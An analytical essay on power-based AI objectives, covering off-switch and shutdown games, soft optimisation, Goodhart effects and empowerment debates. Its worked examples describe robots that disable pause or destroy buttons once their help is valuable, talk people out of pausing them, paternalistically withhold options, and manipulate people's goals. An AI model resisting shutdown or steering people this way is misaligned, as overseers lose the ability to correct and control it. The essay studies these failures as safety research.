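According to the 2026 proposition, the robot keeps the pause button on unless p, q or y − x is too large. That remains true after the correction, but "too large" now includes the sort of help a capable general-purpose assistant might provide. Such a robot would be easy to pause while it was nearly useless, but would resist being paused once people relied on it. Heitzig and Potham list refusing to be destroyed, or sometimes even paused, among the likely effects of their objective.

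*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot a different reason to accept an off switch. The robot works for a person but is unsure whether a planned action would be good for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, so that the person can stop it. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. If the person knows which case applies and stops only the bad action, waiting is worth 0.6. But if the person instead presses the switch at random one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth only 0.18, and the robot does better to bypass the switch.

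The off switch is useful to that robot because a press is evidence that the action is bad. In Heitzig and Potham's scenario, p is the same whether the robot's help is good or bad, so the robot learns nothing from a press. Their robot tolerates the pause button only because being able to pause a robot gives a person one more option.

This matters most when the robot is wrong. Suppose it thinks its help is worth ten bits when it is actually taking over decisions that people would rather make themselves. People would then have good reason to pause it more often, which raises p and makes the robot more likely to disable the button. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot can leave its switch on only if it is uncertain about the human's utilities. Heitzig and Potham's robot is as uncertain as possible about which goal a person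 has, but it is certain of its own measure of their power.

Under the stricter standard in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), an agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The robot breaks the second condition whenever it disables a button. Even with the pause button on, its score rises as p falls, so it has a reason to talk people out of pausing it if it can.

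One alternative is to aim for corrigibility directly. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would presumably not weigh those people's ability to pause it against every other option its help gives them.

Heitzig and Potham suggest two changes that might reduce the conflict without giving up their objective. One is that the robot could assume it may break down at any step. This gives it a reason to keep people capable without it, which raises x and so reduces what the robot loses by pausing. It also loses less by being destroyed, since it doesn't expect to last anyway. With a 2% chance of breaking down at each step, the robot would tolerate a q about three times as high as before.

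The robot could also assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and try to minimise human power. A destroy button would then have a further use, because pressing it might stop a corrupted robot. The papers don't show how likely corruption would have to be for the robot to leave the button enabled.

These results are for a hard optimiser. In the example with 100 and 90 options, a soft robot with β_r = 5 that had to choose one of the three policies permanently would choose almost at random, disabling both buttons 36% of the time, leaving only the pause button on 36% of the time, and leaving both on 28% of the time. But if its help were worth ten bits and p were 5%, it would be about 11 million times as likely to disable both buttons as to leave the pause button on. Soft optimisation therefore makes the robot's choice more random when little is at stake, but hardly weakens its resistance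 when its help is worth a lot.

### The coma pill

A person's own choices can also end their power. In the 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that causes a permanent coma. A robot can give the pill to a person or take it away. While awake, the person has x options, and having the pill adds v, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliably they could put themselves in a coma if they wanted to. In the coma they have one option, staying alive. If they have the pill, they take it with probability p at each step.

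With x = 100, γ_r = 0.99 and ξ = η = 1, the rule follows from comparing two amounts:

1. Having the pill lowers the shortfall at each step from 1/100 to 1/(100 + v), a gain of about v/10,000.
2. A coma raises the shortfall from about 0.01 to 1 at every later step. Discounted, this adds up to about 100.
3. The robot therefore provides the pill only if p × 100 is less than about v/10,000, which means that p must be below about v divided by a million.

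The general rule for large x is that p must be below

((1 − γ_r) / γ_r) × v / x²

Even if v is close to 1, the robot withholds the pill unless it expects the person to take it less than about once in a million steps. If the person already has a pill, the same comparison leads the robot to take it away. A less patient robot is more permissive. With γ_r = 0.5, the limit is about v/10,000.

Heitzig and Potham interpret this as a robot that gives the pill only to a sufficiently rational person who will most probably not take it. But rationality isn't enough to reduce p to one in a million. If the robot treats 101 possible goals as equally likely and one of them is the coma, a perfectly rational person takes the pill about 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times the limit. To hand over the pill, the robot would need a list of more than a million goals or evidence that this person does not want a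 coma. Its designers want it to avoid forming such beliefs about anyone's actual goals.

### How paternalistic is the robot?

Few people would object if a robot kept this pill from a confused patient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point about a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone: it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But the rule for the pill depends only on how likely the person is to take it and what they would lose, so it treats a slip of the hand the same as a decision considered for years. A competent adult's wish to take the pill counts as one option out of 101, and the robot gives it less weight than the 100 options the person would give up.

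The robot would withhold things whose only use is self-harm, but the rule is much less restrictive about risky things that are also useful. Suppose a car doubles someone's options from 100 to 200, but carries a small chance at each step of an accident that leaves the driver in a coma. The robot provides the car if that chance is below about 1 in 20,000. If a step is a day, this allows one such accident in about 54 years of driving.

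Because the rule depends on x², the robot tolerates about 100 times as high a chance that someone will take the pill if they have ten options rather than 100. The person with ten options has less to lose, and an extra option adds more to their score. The robot therefore gives a means of self-harm most readily to the people with the fewest alternatives, although the objective is supposed to favour the least powerful.

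Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to be even less willing to provide means of harming others, because its objective penalises inequality. Their formula doesn't support this in general. If two people have 100 options each and one of them gets the pill, the sum inside the logarithm rises by about 0.99 whichever of them ends up in the coma. A weapon is worse than the pill mainly if it can hurt many people, or if its owner is more likely to use it on others than on themselves.

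A soft robot makes this kind of mistake quite often. Suppose it can only give the pill or keep it, and the person would take the pill with probability 1%. If the robot expects to take the pill back a step later and make no further mistakes, it is about 30 times as likely to keep the pill as to give it at β_r = 5. It would therefore hand over the pill at about 3% of opportunities, and these mistakes accumulate over a long task.

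### Boxes and switches

The robot can also end up with more power than the people it serves, even though its objective never rewards it for having power. In another 2025 scenario, it faces an endless row of boxes that only it can open. Each box contains switches that each control one independent feature of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can hand over switches or use the ones it has kept, but it can't talk.

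Suppose each box has five switches, two of which the person can read. The robot opens the first box, hands over those two, and goes on to the next. It keeps the other three because the person couldn't use them, and the time is better spent on another box. After ten boxes, the person has 20 usable switches, or 20 bits, and the robot has 30.

The robot gets its 30 switches as a by-product, not as a means to its goal. It doesn't use them, because it doesn't know how the person would want them set and flipping them takes time. Research could produce the same imbalance. If an AI system explained all its discoveries but people could understand only some of them, only the system would benefit from the rest.

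The scenario becomes more worrying if the next box opens only after the robot has flipped all the switches it kept from the last one, because the robot will then flip them. The score measures what the person can bring about, not whether they like the world as it is. If one of the switches turns off street lights that the person can't control, the robot loses only time by flipping it.

Even without the artificial-looking ban on talking, the robot wouldn't necessarily explain the remaining switches. Suppose opening a box and handing over two readable switches takes three steps, while explaining and handing over one of the remaining switches takes two. Opening boxes gives the person two bits every three steps, compared with one bit every two steps for explaining. The robot therefore opens boxes first, and since the row never ends, it never explains any switches.

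The robot's switches do no harm as long as it keeps the right objective, but they become dangerous if someone steals or corrupts the robot. A robot that takes into account that it might be corrupted would have some reason to hold fewer switches, though Heitzig and Potham do not apply that idea to the boxes.

### Switches that destroy the world

Heitzig and Potham then suppose that some of the switches destroy the world, and that their share grows from box to box. A hard optimiser with a correct world model can keep opening boxes because it never touches those switches. A soft robot has a small chance of flipping one, so at some point the next box is no longer worth the risk. A robot with a smaller β_r reaches that point earlier, but it is also more likely to open another box by mistake.

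Suppose the person has 2 bits and would have 3 with the readable switches from the next box. The box also contains 20 switches that would each leave the person with 0 bits. Once the box is open, the robot chooses once whether to flip one of those 20 switches or leave them all alone.

At β_r = 2, the robot is 64 times as likely to leave the switches alone as to flip any particular one. With 20 switches, it flips one with probability 20/84, or 24%. If it foresees this, it expects an average shortfall of 0.33 after opening the box, compared with 0.25 if the box stays closed. It is better not to open a box with more than ten such switches. At β_r = 5, that limit rises to 5,461.

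The robot may open the box even when it calculates that the box should stay closed. At β_r = 2, the odds against opening it are only (0.33/0.25)², or about 1.8 to 1, so the robot opens it 36% of the time.

Heitzig and Potham address this by having the robot plan with a low β_r and act with a higher one. The table compares this split with the alternatives for the box with 20 destructive switches.

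| β_r for planning | β_r for acting | Opens the box | Destroys the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Infinity | 100% | 0% |
| Infinity | 2 | 80% | 19% |
| 2 | 2 | 36% | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | 97% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 5 | 19% | 0.01% |

The worst combination is a robot that acts at random fairly often but plans as if it never will. The split that Heitzig and Potham suggest makes destruction least likely among the soft robots, but it loses most of the benefit. On the robot's own measure, the split gives the person the equivalent of 2.1 bits, compared with 2.95 for a robot that uses β_r = 5 for both. The split is worthwhile only if the designers suspect that the robot will act at random more often than a β_r of 5 implies.

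A standard exercise in reinforcement learning shows the same effect. An agent that sometimes moves at random must cross a grid with a cliff along one side, and the shortest route follows the edge. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a Q-learning agent scores each step as if all its later steps will be the best ones, so it learns the route along the edge and sometimes falls off. Another method, SARSA, scores each step using the moves the agent actually makes, including the random ones, and learns a route further from the cliff. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reproduces both routes in simulations with a 30% chance of a random move.

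That introduction also describes the common practice of training Q-learning agents with random moves and then switching the randomness off. This stops the falls, but the agent still walks along the edge. If a designer did the same with a SARSA agent, it would keep its distance from the cliff and stop making random moves, which is close to what Heitzig and Potham want.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) gets a similar result from a soft planning rule that penalises the agent for departing from random behaviour. Early in training, the agent prefers routes far from the cliff, where moving at random does little damage. The agent learns to avoid the cliff even better than a variant of SARSA does.

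Planning with a low β_r could also make the robot easier to pause. A robot that expects to make mistakes will expect its help to be worth less, and in the corrected formula, each one-bit drop in that expected worth roughly doubles the p it tolerates. Neither paper includes this analysis, and the effect would fade if the designers raised the β_r used for planning as the robot became more reliable.

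## Whether soft optimisation makes an imperfect measure safe

Heitzig and Potham recommend soft optimisation mainly because they expect their score to be wrong somewhere. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every measure of human power and every world model omits or misjudges something that matters.
2. Strong optimisation drives whatever the measure omits to harmful extremes.
3. A soft policy pushes less hard, so it does less of this damage.
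4. Avoiding the damage is worth the performance that the robot loses.

The measure leaves out power that only a group has, for example, and ignores whether people like the world as it is. Heitzig and Potham present the choice of β_r as a trade-off between two risks. With a low β_r, the robot more often takes actions that the measure correctly rates as disempowering, while with a high β_r it more often takes actions that only seem empowering.

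### What happens to the things a score leaves out

Both of their papers cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) for the harm done by strong optimisation. In that paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's score includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and the robot keeps changing the world until its score can't rise any further.

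Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the score counts only the first two. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose no value can fall below zero, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

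| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Robot's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot does some good at first, because revenue and engagement start very low. After the halfway point, each gain in the score does more harm than good, and the site ends up worse than it began.

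Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could raise its score by taking a little more from that attribute. The second gives the exact conditions under which the loss has no limit, whichever attributes the score includes. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptably bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually produce the first condition.

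The theorem matters for a power score when raising the score reduces something the score omits. For example, if a robot can open doors sooner by tracking where people are, and the score omits privacy, the robot will keep reducing people's privacy as long as more tracking saves any time. The theorem gives no reason to expect damage to something the robot can preserve without lowering its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, neither of which involves choosing actions at random. The first is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that its score omits, which is hard when nobody has a full list of attributes. The second is to let people replace the score at regular intervals. This works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world only slightly between replacements, and always has a score containing the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource.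 If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

Experiments show the same rise and fall with learned scores. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised against a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings, and measured the results with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the first model's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. It still treats the experiment as the main demonstration of over-optimisation, but cautions that the gold standard was itself a program. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also cites the experiment to show the effect of increasing optimisation pressure, alongside proposals for limiting that pressure. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern occurs with learned rewards,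 though its reward was unrelated to human power.

### Small errors and large ones

A Boltzmann policy protects well against small errors in the score but hardly at all against large ones. Suppose a robot can choose among a million equally good actions and one harmful action that it overrates. The table shows how likely the robot is to take the harmful action. The quantiliser starts from a uniform base distribution and keeps the top 1% of actions.

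| Lead of the harmful action, by mistake | Hard optimisation | Boltzmann, β_r = 5 | Quantiliser, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 100% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| 4 bits | 100% | 51% | 0.01% |
| 5 bits | 100% | 97% | 0.01% |
| 20 bits | 100% | Practically 100% | 0.01% |

The change comes at about 4 bits, which is log₂(1,000,000)/β_r. Lowering β_r raises this threshold, but the robot then also ignores real advantages of the same size, because the formula uses only the estimated score.

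Errors of several bits are easy to produce. When every history counted as a goal, the board of useless switches scored 9.2 bits, while the controls that let the person reach real goals scored less than 5. At β_r = 5, a robot using those scores prefers the switches by more than a million to one. To make an error of 20 bits, a robot would have to estimate that an action gives someone about a million options when it gives them one.

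The world model can be wrong even if the measure is right. For the person choosing from a menu with β_h = 2, six options give 1.09 bits and fifty give −0.22. If the robot wrongly assumes that β_h is 5, it calculates 2.49 bits for six options and 4.82 for fifty. With β_r = 5, it then favours the fifty-option menu by about 3,200 to 1, although that menu is 1.3 bits worse. Heitzig and Potham call this danger "wishful thinking". They warn that it could come from how the world model is trained, its level of detail or the list of goals, and they want independent teams to attack the whole design.

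They also hope that random choices will help the robot improve its world model. This should work best for actions that the robot underrates, because a hard optimiser never tries them. Hard and soft optimisers will both soon try an overrated action and learn from the result, but that is too late if the harm is irreversible. Exploration also can't make up for what the score leaves out. If the score omits privacy, a robot may learn how much tracking people reduces their privacy and still have no reason to stop.

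### When errors have heavy tails

The harm from overrated actions depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for agents with a KL penalty, which penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy. They treat the score as the true value plus an error. An error has a *heavy tail* if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, and a *light tail* otherwise.

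Suppose the error has a heavy tail under the reference policy, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. An agent could make errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time, or errors above a million happen 0.001% of the time. Either change would raise its average score by about 15. The table compares the penalty for these changes with the penalty under a light tail, where the error exceeds t with probability 2^(−t) and the gain is about 10.

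| Change in the policy | Penalty with the heavy tail | Penalty with the light tail |
|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1,000, 1% of the time | 0.22 bits | 9.9 bits |
| Errors above 1,000,000, 0.001% of the time | 0.0004 bits | 10.0 bits |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has a heavy tail, the agent can raise its score as much as it likes with a penalty as close to zero as it likes, while the true value stays no better than under the reference policy. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A similar problem affects a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the satisficer's threshold makes the average true value fall back to what it was without any selection.

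The result is much better if the error has light tails and is independent of the true value. Suppose both follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 bit, and the robot has a very large number of actions. A Boltzmann policy with β_r = 5 then raises the average of each by about 3.5 bits, so the true value rises by half as much as the robot expects. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, when the error is light-tailed and independent, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit.

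The weak assumption is that the error is independent of the true value. In one counterexample, the true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero for every true value. But a score of 10 requires either a true value ten standard deviations above the mean or an error about five standard deviations above zero. The large error is far more likely, so selecting for very high scores yields actions of average true value.

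Kwa and colleagues also examined real reward models. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found none that would make a KL penalty ineffective. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, for a penalty of about 19 bits. Because Gao and colleagues still saw over-optimisation, Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice errors depend on true value.

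The individual power score cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals on the list, so the version of the theorem with unlimited false gains does not apply to it. This is an advantage over an unbounded reward, but a limited one, because a list of a million goals still allows errors of about 20 bits. A power score is also likely to break the independence condition. For example, a plan might give people many options through one fragile machine. If the world model omits ways for the machine to fail, the plan may score well and turn out badly for that same reason.

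### Slips and slow drift

A robot that optimises softly also makes mistakes when its score is correct. If the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the correct action at each step, as in the breakable key example, it has only about a 5% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

Raising β_r reduces the slips but also makes the robot more sensitive to errors in the score. The middle column below gives the β_r needed for a 95% chance of no slip if each step offers one right action and one that is 1 bit worse. For the earlier choice among a million good actions, the last column gives the false lead at which a robot with that β_r takes the harmful action half the time.

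| Steps in the task | β_r needed | False lead that misleads the robot half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 | 1.8 bits |
| 10,000 | 17.6 | 1.1 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2 | 0.8 bits |

A designer who needs the robot to be reliable over a long task therefore has to use a β_r at which quite small errors determine what it does.

Small biases also accumulate. Suppose that at every step a robot chooses between two actions. The first scores 0.1 bits higher but uses up one unit of something the score omits, and the second restores one unit. At β_r = 5, the robot chooses the first, harmful action 59% of the time. After 1,000 steps it has used up a net total of about 172 units on average, compared with 1,000 for a hard optimiser, so it moves towards the same extreme about six times more slowly.

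This delay may be the main benefit of soft optimisation, because it gives people time to correct the score, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy. This works only if people notice what is being lost and the robot lets them change its objective. A robot that hard-optimises Heitzig and Potham's objective disables its pause button once its help is valuable enough, and soft optimisation barely weakens that tendency when the stakes are high.

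### Setting the strength from the size of the error

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) defends a more careful form of soft optimisation, in which designers measure how reliable the score is and limit the optimisation accordingly. Gillen starts from Taylor's quantiliser, which makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. The average harm of any kind is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution.

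Suppose that, for actions drawn from the base, the score differs from the true value by at most 0.005 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the scores are spread evenly over that scale. A quantiliser's average score is then 1 − q/2, and its average error is at most 0.005/q. The guaranteed true value is the difference between the two:

| Fraction kept, q | Average score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true value |
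|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

Keeping the top 10% gives the best guarantee. Optimising ten times harder loses everything the selection gained. If the average error were a hundred times smaller, the best q would be 1%, so designers can safely optimise harder as the score improves. This is a better argument for softness than the one for a fixed β_r, because the limit holds however large the error is for any single action.

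In Gillen's own version, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible value functions, with a measured limit on how badly that distribution describes ordinary actions. The best policy sometimes avoids the highest-scoring actions altogether, because their estimates are too uncertain. Designers can estimate the limit by testing the score on examples held back from training. Purely theoretical limits tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that guarantees an error rate of at most about 16% for a program that recognises handwritten digits, when the true rate is about 1.8%.

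Someone would have to judge the true effect of many ordinary actions on human power, including effects on whatever the formula omits. Heitzig and Potham want to avoid relying on detailed data about particular people, but a sample of outcomes that people have judged might be enough.

Commenters on Gillen's post pointed out that a series of likely actions can form a very unlikely plan. If an agent quantilises each of 100 steps with q = 50%, a harmful sequence can become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Gillen proposes applying the limit to whole plans and drawing each action given the earlier ones, which keeps the factor at 1/q. This requires probabilities for whole plans, which are hard to obtain. He also admits that a quantiliser might build a successor that maximises, and that developers will be tempted to loosen the limit because quantilisers perform worse. He sees the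 method as a way to get bounded help with safety research before a more permanent solution exists.

### Power as a limit instead of a target

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper suggests another way to reduce the pressure on the score. The robot could pursue a different task, such as assisting one person, and treat human power as a constraint. An action is permissible if

expected total shortfall after the action ≤ 2^(−η × P) / (1 − γ_r)

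The right-hand side is the total shortfall if people's power stayed at its present level forever. With P = 2, η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, it is 0.25/0.01 = 25. The robot may take an action that leads to a total shortfall of 24 but not one that leads to 30.

Soft optimisation removes the reason to keep raising measured power, so a million useless switches would no longer attract the robot. Errors still matter at the boundary between permissible and impermissible actions. If the robot's other task rewards a harmful action, an error just large enough to make that action look permissible could lead the robot to take it. The other task could also lead the robot to harm anything the power score omits.

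The limit changes with P. If an accident reduces P from 2 to 1, the permitted total rises from 25 to 50, and the robot may leave people at the lower level. If P rises to 3, the permitted total falls to 12.5, and the robot is no longer permitted to let P return to 2. A robot that foresees this might avoid giving people a temporary gain because it would restrict the robot's other work. Fixing the limit at the starting level of long-term power would avoid both effects, but Heitzig and Potham note that constraints like this may leave the robot with no permissible action.

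### Planning for a robot that fails

The same paper proposes that the robot plan for a probability of failing at each step that is greater than 1 − γ_r, or more than 1% when γ_r = 0.99. At exactly 1%, the robot expects to be working for about half of the future, weighted by its discount factor. At 2%, it expects to be working for about a third.

Suppose a robot can open doors for someone every day, which gives them 3 bits while the robot works and 1 bit after it fails. Or it can hand over a key that gives them 2 bits permanently. With ξ = η = 1, the shortfalls per step are 1/8 and then 1/2 for the first plan, and 1/4 for the second. A robot that expects to last forever opens the doors itself, while one that expects a chance of failure above about 0.5% per step hands over the key. Accounting for its own failure is therefore a useful safeguard against dependence, whether the robot optimises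 hard or softly.

Heitzig and Potham also propose that the robot account for the possibility that it becomes corrupted and minimises human power. Their recipe reverses the sign of P while the robot is corrupted, and the sign of L at the moment of corruption. Taken literally, this makes corruption look attractive, because L comes from a sum of shortfalls and is usually negative for a long future. With P = 2 at every step, η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, L is −4.6. If a corrupted robot instead keeps P at 0 forever, its score is −6.6, which becomes +6.6 in the healthy robot's calculation. A designer could fix this by using the reversed score only to predict what a corrupted robot would do, then judging the result with the ordinary L.

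Neither safeguard corrects the measure. For example, a robot that hands over keys because it may break down still counts useless switches as power if they are on its list of goals.

### Testing the trade-off

In the 2025 grid experiment, Heitzig and Potham raised β_r to 5 during training and compared no other final value. Their 2026 paper leaves all empirical validation to a companion paper. Researchers could test the effect of β_r directly by borrowing Gao and colleagues' design. They would train robots on a power score with a known omission, at several values of β_r, and judge them all by a fuller score. They would also have to vary the number of actions and the length of the task, because the same β_r can produce very different behaviour in different worlds.

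The Lunar Lander copilot hovered instead of landing when its empowerment bonus had too much weight. Such a test might find something similar, although that result concerns the weight of the bonus, not β_r.

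## Whether more power serves the person, and where manipulation escapes the measure

Designers use soft optimisation to limit the damage from errors in a power score, but a person can end up worse off even when the score is accurate. They may want to use up their options or give some up permanently, and an assistant can change what they want while leaving every option open.

### The case that power is almost enough

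Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because people with very different values need much the same things first. Someone who wants to write operas and someone who wants to cure a disease both do better with health, money, knowledge and time. He expects this overlap to grow as the planning horizon lengthens. He claims that for a wide range of values, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the plan that maximises a person's power is nearly the plan that best serves their values.

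He sets out four statements and says that at least one of them must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking power.
2. A rough measure of power is not a useful motive for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with human-level ability across most tasks.
3. An AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. An AGI that empowers others differs from a selfish one only in whose power its objective counts.

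Cannell finds the first three hard to believe because long plans need resources, which makes power a useful goal, and because a capable planner has to predict both itself and the people around it. If the fourth is true, engineers who can build a selfish AGI could build a helpful one by using the same machinery to increase people's power. He adds that nearly every technical objection to the helpful AGI also applies to the selfish one, so a critic who fears the selfish one can't easily dismiss the helpful one.

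One reader commented that all four statements could be false, so the list has a gap. Applying the machinery to people might take much more than changing one input. Another reader asked how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Most of us understand the word "empower" but have no idea how to do this, so an AI that learned the concept from everyday examples might not know how to extend it to strange ones. The same reader doubted that training would reliably produce the right motive. An AI bothered by people's helplessness could help them, but it could also avoid thinking about them or stop counting them as people who matter.

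Cannell's argument from change is stronger. People's values change, so a model of those values becomes less accurate over time, while money and health stay useful under most values a person might come to hold.

Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argued in 2023 that an AI system that does what people intend can still deplete their agency, because it also shapes what they intend later. They therefore want designers to make long-term human agency a separate aim from the start. For example, someone who lets an assistant plan every journey might stop learning their way around town, and after a year think only of going to places it has suggested. The assistant has carried out every request, so testing only whether it obeys would not reveal this loss of agency.

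A measure of goal attainment would capture part of this loss. The value of C for a place falls if the person would no longer know how to get there. But if the robot's model predicts that the robot will be there to guide them, C stays high, and the loss appears only if the model allows for the robot's failure.

Cannell's argument is weakest where it moves from "power helps with most goals" to "maximising power is the same as pursuing them". The theorem by Turner and colleagues supports only the first claim. Suppose a person's savings grow by 5% a year, and they discount the next year's enjoyment by 1%. Waiting one more year multiplies the value of spending by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, so waiting is always better than spending now, and someone who follows this rule never spends anything. In the limit where Cannell's plans for gaining power and for pursuing goals coincide, both may postpone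 the goals forever.

He accepts a version of this point. The word "almost" in his title refers to short-term wants, which he would cover with learned human values. That still requires working out what people want, but over short periods, which he thinks is easier.

### Giving options up

The commenter JenniferRM imagined living for 500 years with such an AI's help and then deciding, after long thought, that she wanted to die. Cannell answered that an AI serving only her power would not want her to give up, though by then she might be so powerful that its wishes wouldn't matter. An AI serving all of humanity might accept some such deaths, because humanity's total power would hardly change. That reasoning should worry people who want to live, because an unwanted death would also hardly change the total.

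Cannell later argued that preventing suicide counts in favour of his proposal. He imagines a contented man called Bob who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray gives him a small brain tumour. Before the accident, Bob would want someone to step in if this happened, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. The example is persuasive when the wish to die comes from a treatable illness, but it doesn't settle what to do when the wish survives treatment and reflection. Another commenter noted that several countries permit euthanasia, and Cannell conceded that his convergence argument fails for a person who wants to die.

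Goal-based power keeps this conflict. Heitzig and Potham's robot withholds the coma pill from almost everyone, whatever their reasons.

Other examples in the comments were less final, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who choose to be tied to a tree. These people want to commit to a decision and accept that it limits them for a while. Goal-based power works better here because it counts the trip itself as a goal. Suppose someone has eight options on land, and a submarine adds a ninth but leaves them only two during a ten-hour trip. With one-hour steps, ξ = η = 1 and no discounting, the robot prefers to keep the submarine available if the person spends at least 270 hours, or about 11 days, on land between trips.

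This tolerance depends on knowing the person's habits. A robot that treats the nine goals as equally likely at every step would expect a trip about every nine hours, and would keep the submarine in port. The protest raises another difficulty. It works only if the protester can't easily leave, so a robot that stands by with a knife to cut the rope spoils the protest by preserving the protester's options.

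### Saving, spending and landing

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, argued that an AI that wants someone to be powerful would oppose their using that power, because using it would leave them with less. The AI would prefer to turn them into a person who wants power for its own sake, and it would do the same to a sadist. He compared changing values to water running downhill, since many rivers lead to the ocean and water that gets there carries no trace of where it began.

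Cannell gave several answers:

- The AI gains nothing by changing a person's long-term values, because its objective doesn't refer to them. He allows that it might want to make the person more patient.
- An AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth for them than to reshape them into better earners.
- Much spending converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, whereas an expensive meal alone at home buys only pleasure.
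- Designers could match the AI's discount rate to the person's.

The third answer is true of many purchases but odd as a defence, since few people see their friends mainly for the influence.

The commenter who raised the submarine example also cited the hovering Lunar Lander copilot. Cannell replied that the game is too short, and that a longer horizon would favour a safe landing because a real pilot has limited fuel and a life to lead after landing. The commenter answered that a target that needs such careful tuning is not safe to maximise.

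Goal-based power rules out keeping a pilot in the air forever, but it doesn't rule out delaying the landing. Suppose a pilot can land at any of four sites, and landing ends the game and leaves the pilot with 0 bits of power from then on. The robot fixes in advance the probability of permitting each landing attempt. The table assumes discount factors of 0.99, ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1. A smaller total shortfall is better.

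| Chance of permitting each attempt | Average number of attempts | C for each site | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.99 | 99.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 93.6 |
| 2.2% | 45 | 0.69 | 85.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.50 | 100.5 |

A robot that never permits a landing does worst, because the pilot can't reach any site. But the best policy still refuses about 44 of every 45 attempts, since a pilot who has yet to land still has a choice of sites. Cannell's point about life after landing holds here, because the robot does best to let the pilot land at once if the pilot also has four options on the ground. His suggestion about discounting helps less, because at γ_r = 0.5 the robot still refuses about nine attempts in ten and also gives much less weight to what people can do later.

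Goal-based power does fully avoid one objection to Cannell. A commenter described a box that encrypts whatever a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. As with the keypad, channel capacity doesn't depend on whether the person knows the code, so with 16 possible futures the capacity is 4 bits. A person who can't break the code gets the future they want one time in 16, so at ζ = 2 their individual power is log₂ (16 × 1/256), or −4 bits.

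### Counsel and manipulation

All of these objections take the person's goals as given. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, points out that other people and machines can change those goals. An AI with the goal of staying on could disable its off switch, or it could talk its supervisor out of wanting to press it. Most people would say that both undermine the supervisor. But a good adviser also changes what people want, and Byrnes finds no principled line between such advice and manipulation.

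He is looking for what the researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition precise enough to hold up when a powerful optimiser works against it. He doubts that empowerment or manipulation has one, because of how people think about free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and call it manipulation. This treats a will as if nothing caused it, but desires have causes, including hormones, upbringing and the last conversation someone had. The better an AI can predict how these would affect a person, the less use it has for the idea that the choice began with them.

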